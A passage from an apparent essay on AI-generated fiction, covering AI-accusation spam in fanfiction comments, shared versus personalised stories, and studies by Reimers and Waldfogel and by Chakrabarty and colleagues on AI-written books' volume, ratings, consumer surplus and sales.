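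Comments have become less trustworthy as well. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) describes automated messages that accuse writers of using AI, often to advertise AI-detection services. One writer interviewed for the article, who also researches fanfiction, said she reads every review and that frequent commenters sometimes become long-term editors of her drafts or friends in person. A writer who suspects that every comment comes from a bot is less likely to make such friends. This harm comes from AI text posted in public, not from private reading, and it affects people who have never asked a chatbot for a story.

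### Whether personalised stories crowd out shared ones

Gupta and colleagues also argue that communities need shared texts. Book clubs, classrooms and fan sites depend on several people having read the same thing. If each person reads stories made only for them, they suggest, stories may reach the point where "nobody else cares".

Fanfiction is a partial counterexample. *Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that AO3 has more than 14 million works in over 68,000 fandoms, so most of its readers have never seen most of its stories. They can still talk to each other because they share the original book or game. Many WildChat stories rely on shared worlds in the same way. People may need to share only a few well-known works, not every variation on them. Somebody still has to write and sell those works, so the book market is relevant.

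Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through an AI detector. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. These figures cover every kind of book, and some of the fastest growth was in non-fiction such as travel guides.

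Few people read the AI books. After adjusting for category and release date, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that these books get about 61% fewer ratings than other books. Most of the gap exists because less experienced and less popular authors adopted AI more. When the researchers compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Authors who were active before chatbots released more books after 2023.

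They also estimated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from books beyond what they pay. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ measures how appealing each book is. A book that hardly anyone wants adds almost nothing to the sum, so thousands of them may not matter much. Suppose human-written books contribute 1 to the sum and AI books add another 0.1 (invented numbers). The surplus then rises from ln 2, or 0.693, to ln 2.1, or 0.742, a gain of 7%.

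Seven percent is close to Reimers and Waldfogel's actual estimate for 2025, which came from a more detailed version of the model. In the first version of the paper, in January 2026, they had put the possible long-run gain at a quarter to a half. In the newest abstract, where "Usage" replaces "Quality" in the title, they give no figure and say that AI books raised the surplus "only modestly". The estimate has clearly depended on the method, and the later estimates deserve more weight because they use AI detection.

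Self-published novelists may be doing worse than this suggests. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published genre novels for AI writing and matched them to daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales around each book's launch. Their share of all quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

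In the paper's most dramatic comparison, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Part of this comes from the sample, which contains only books published since January 2023. The catalogue therefore starts almost empty, and it would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if writers had released the same number of books every quarter. Older books also tend to sell less, which lowers average revenue per book.

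A fairer comparison uses each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days or so on sale. For books with no AI text, that revenue fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy, the supernatural and horror, and where AI had spread least. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is observational, and tastes or prices may have changed too. These results don't contradict Reimers and Waldfogel's finding about established authors, who could be publishing more books and earning less from each.

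None of this is evidence of solipsistic reading, because people who sell AI novels are trying to reach other people. If someone asked a chatbot for the next instalment instead of buying one, these figures would show only one fewer sale. An audiobook service such as Storytel could look for such people by asking subscribers when they started using story generators and checking whether they listened less afterwards.
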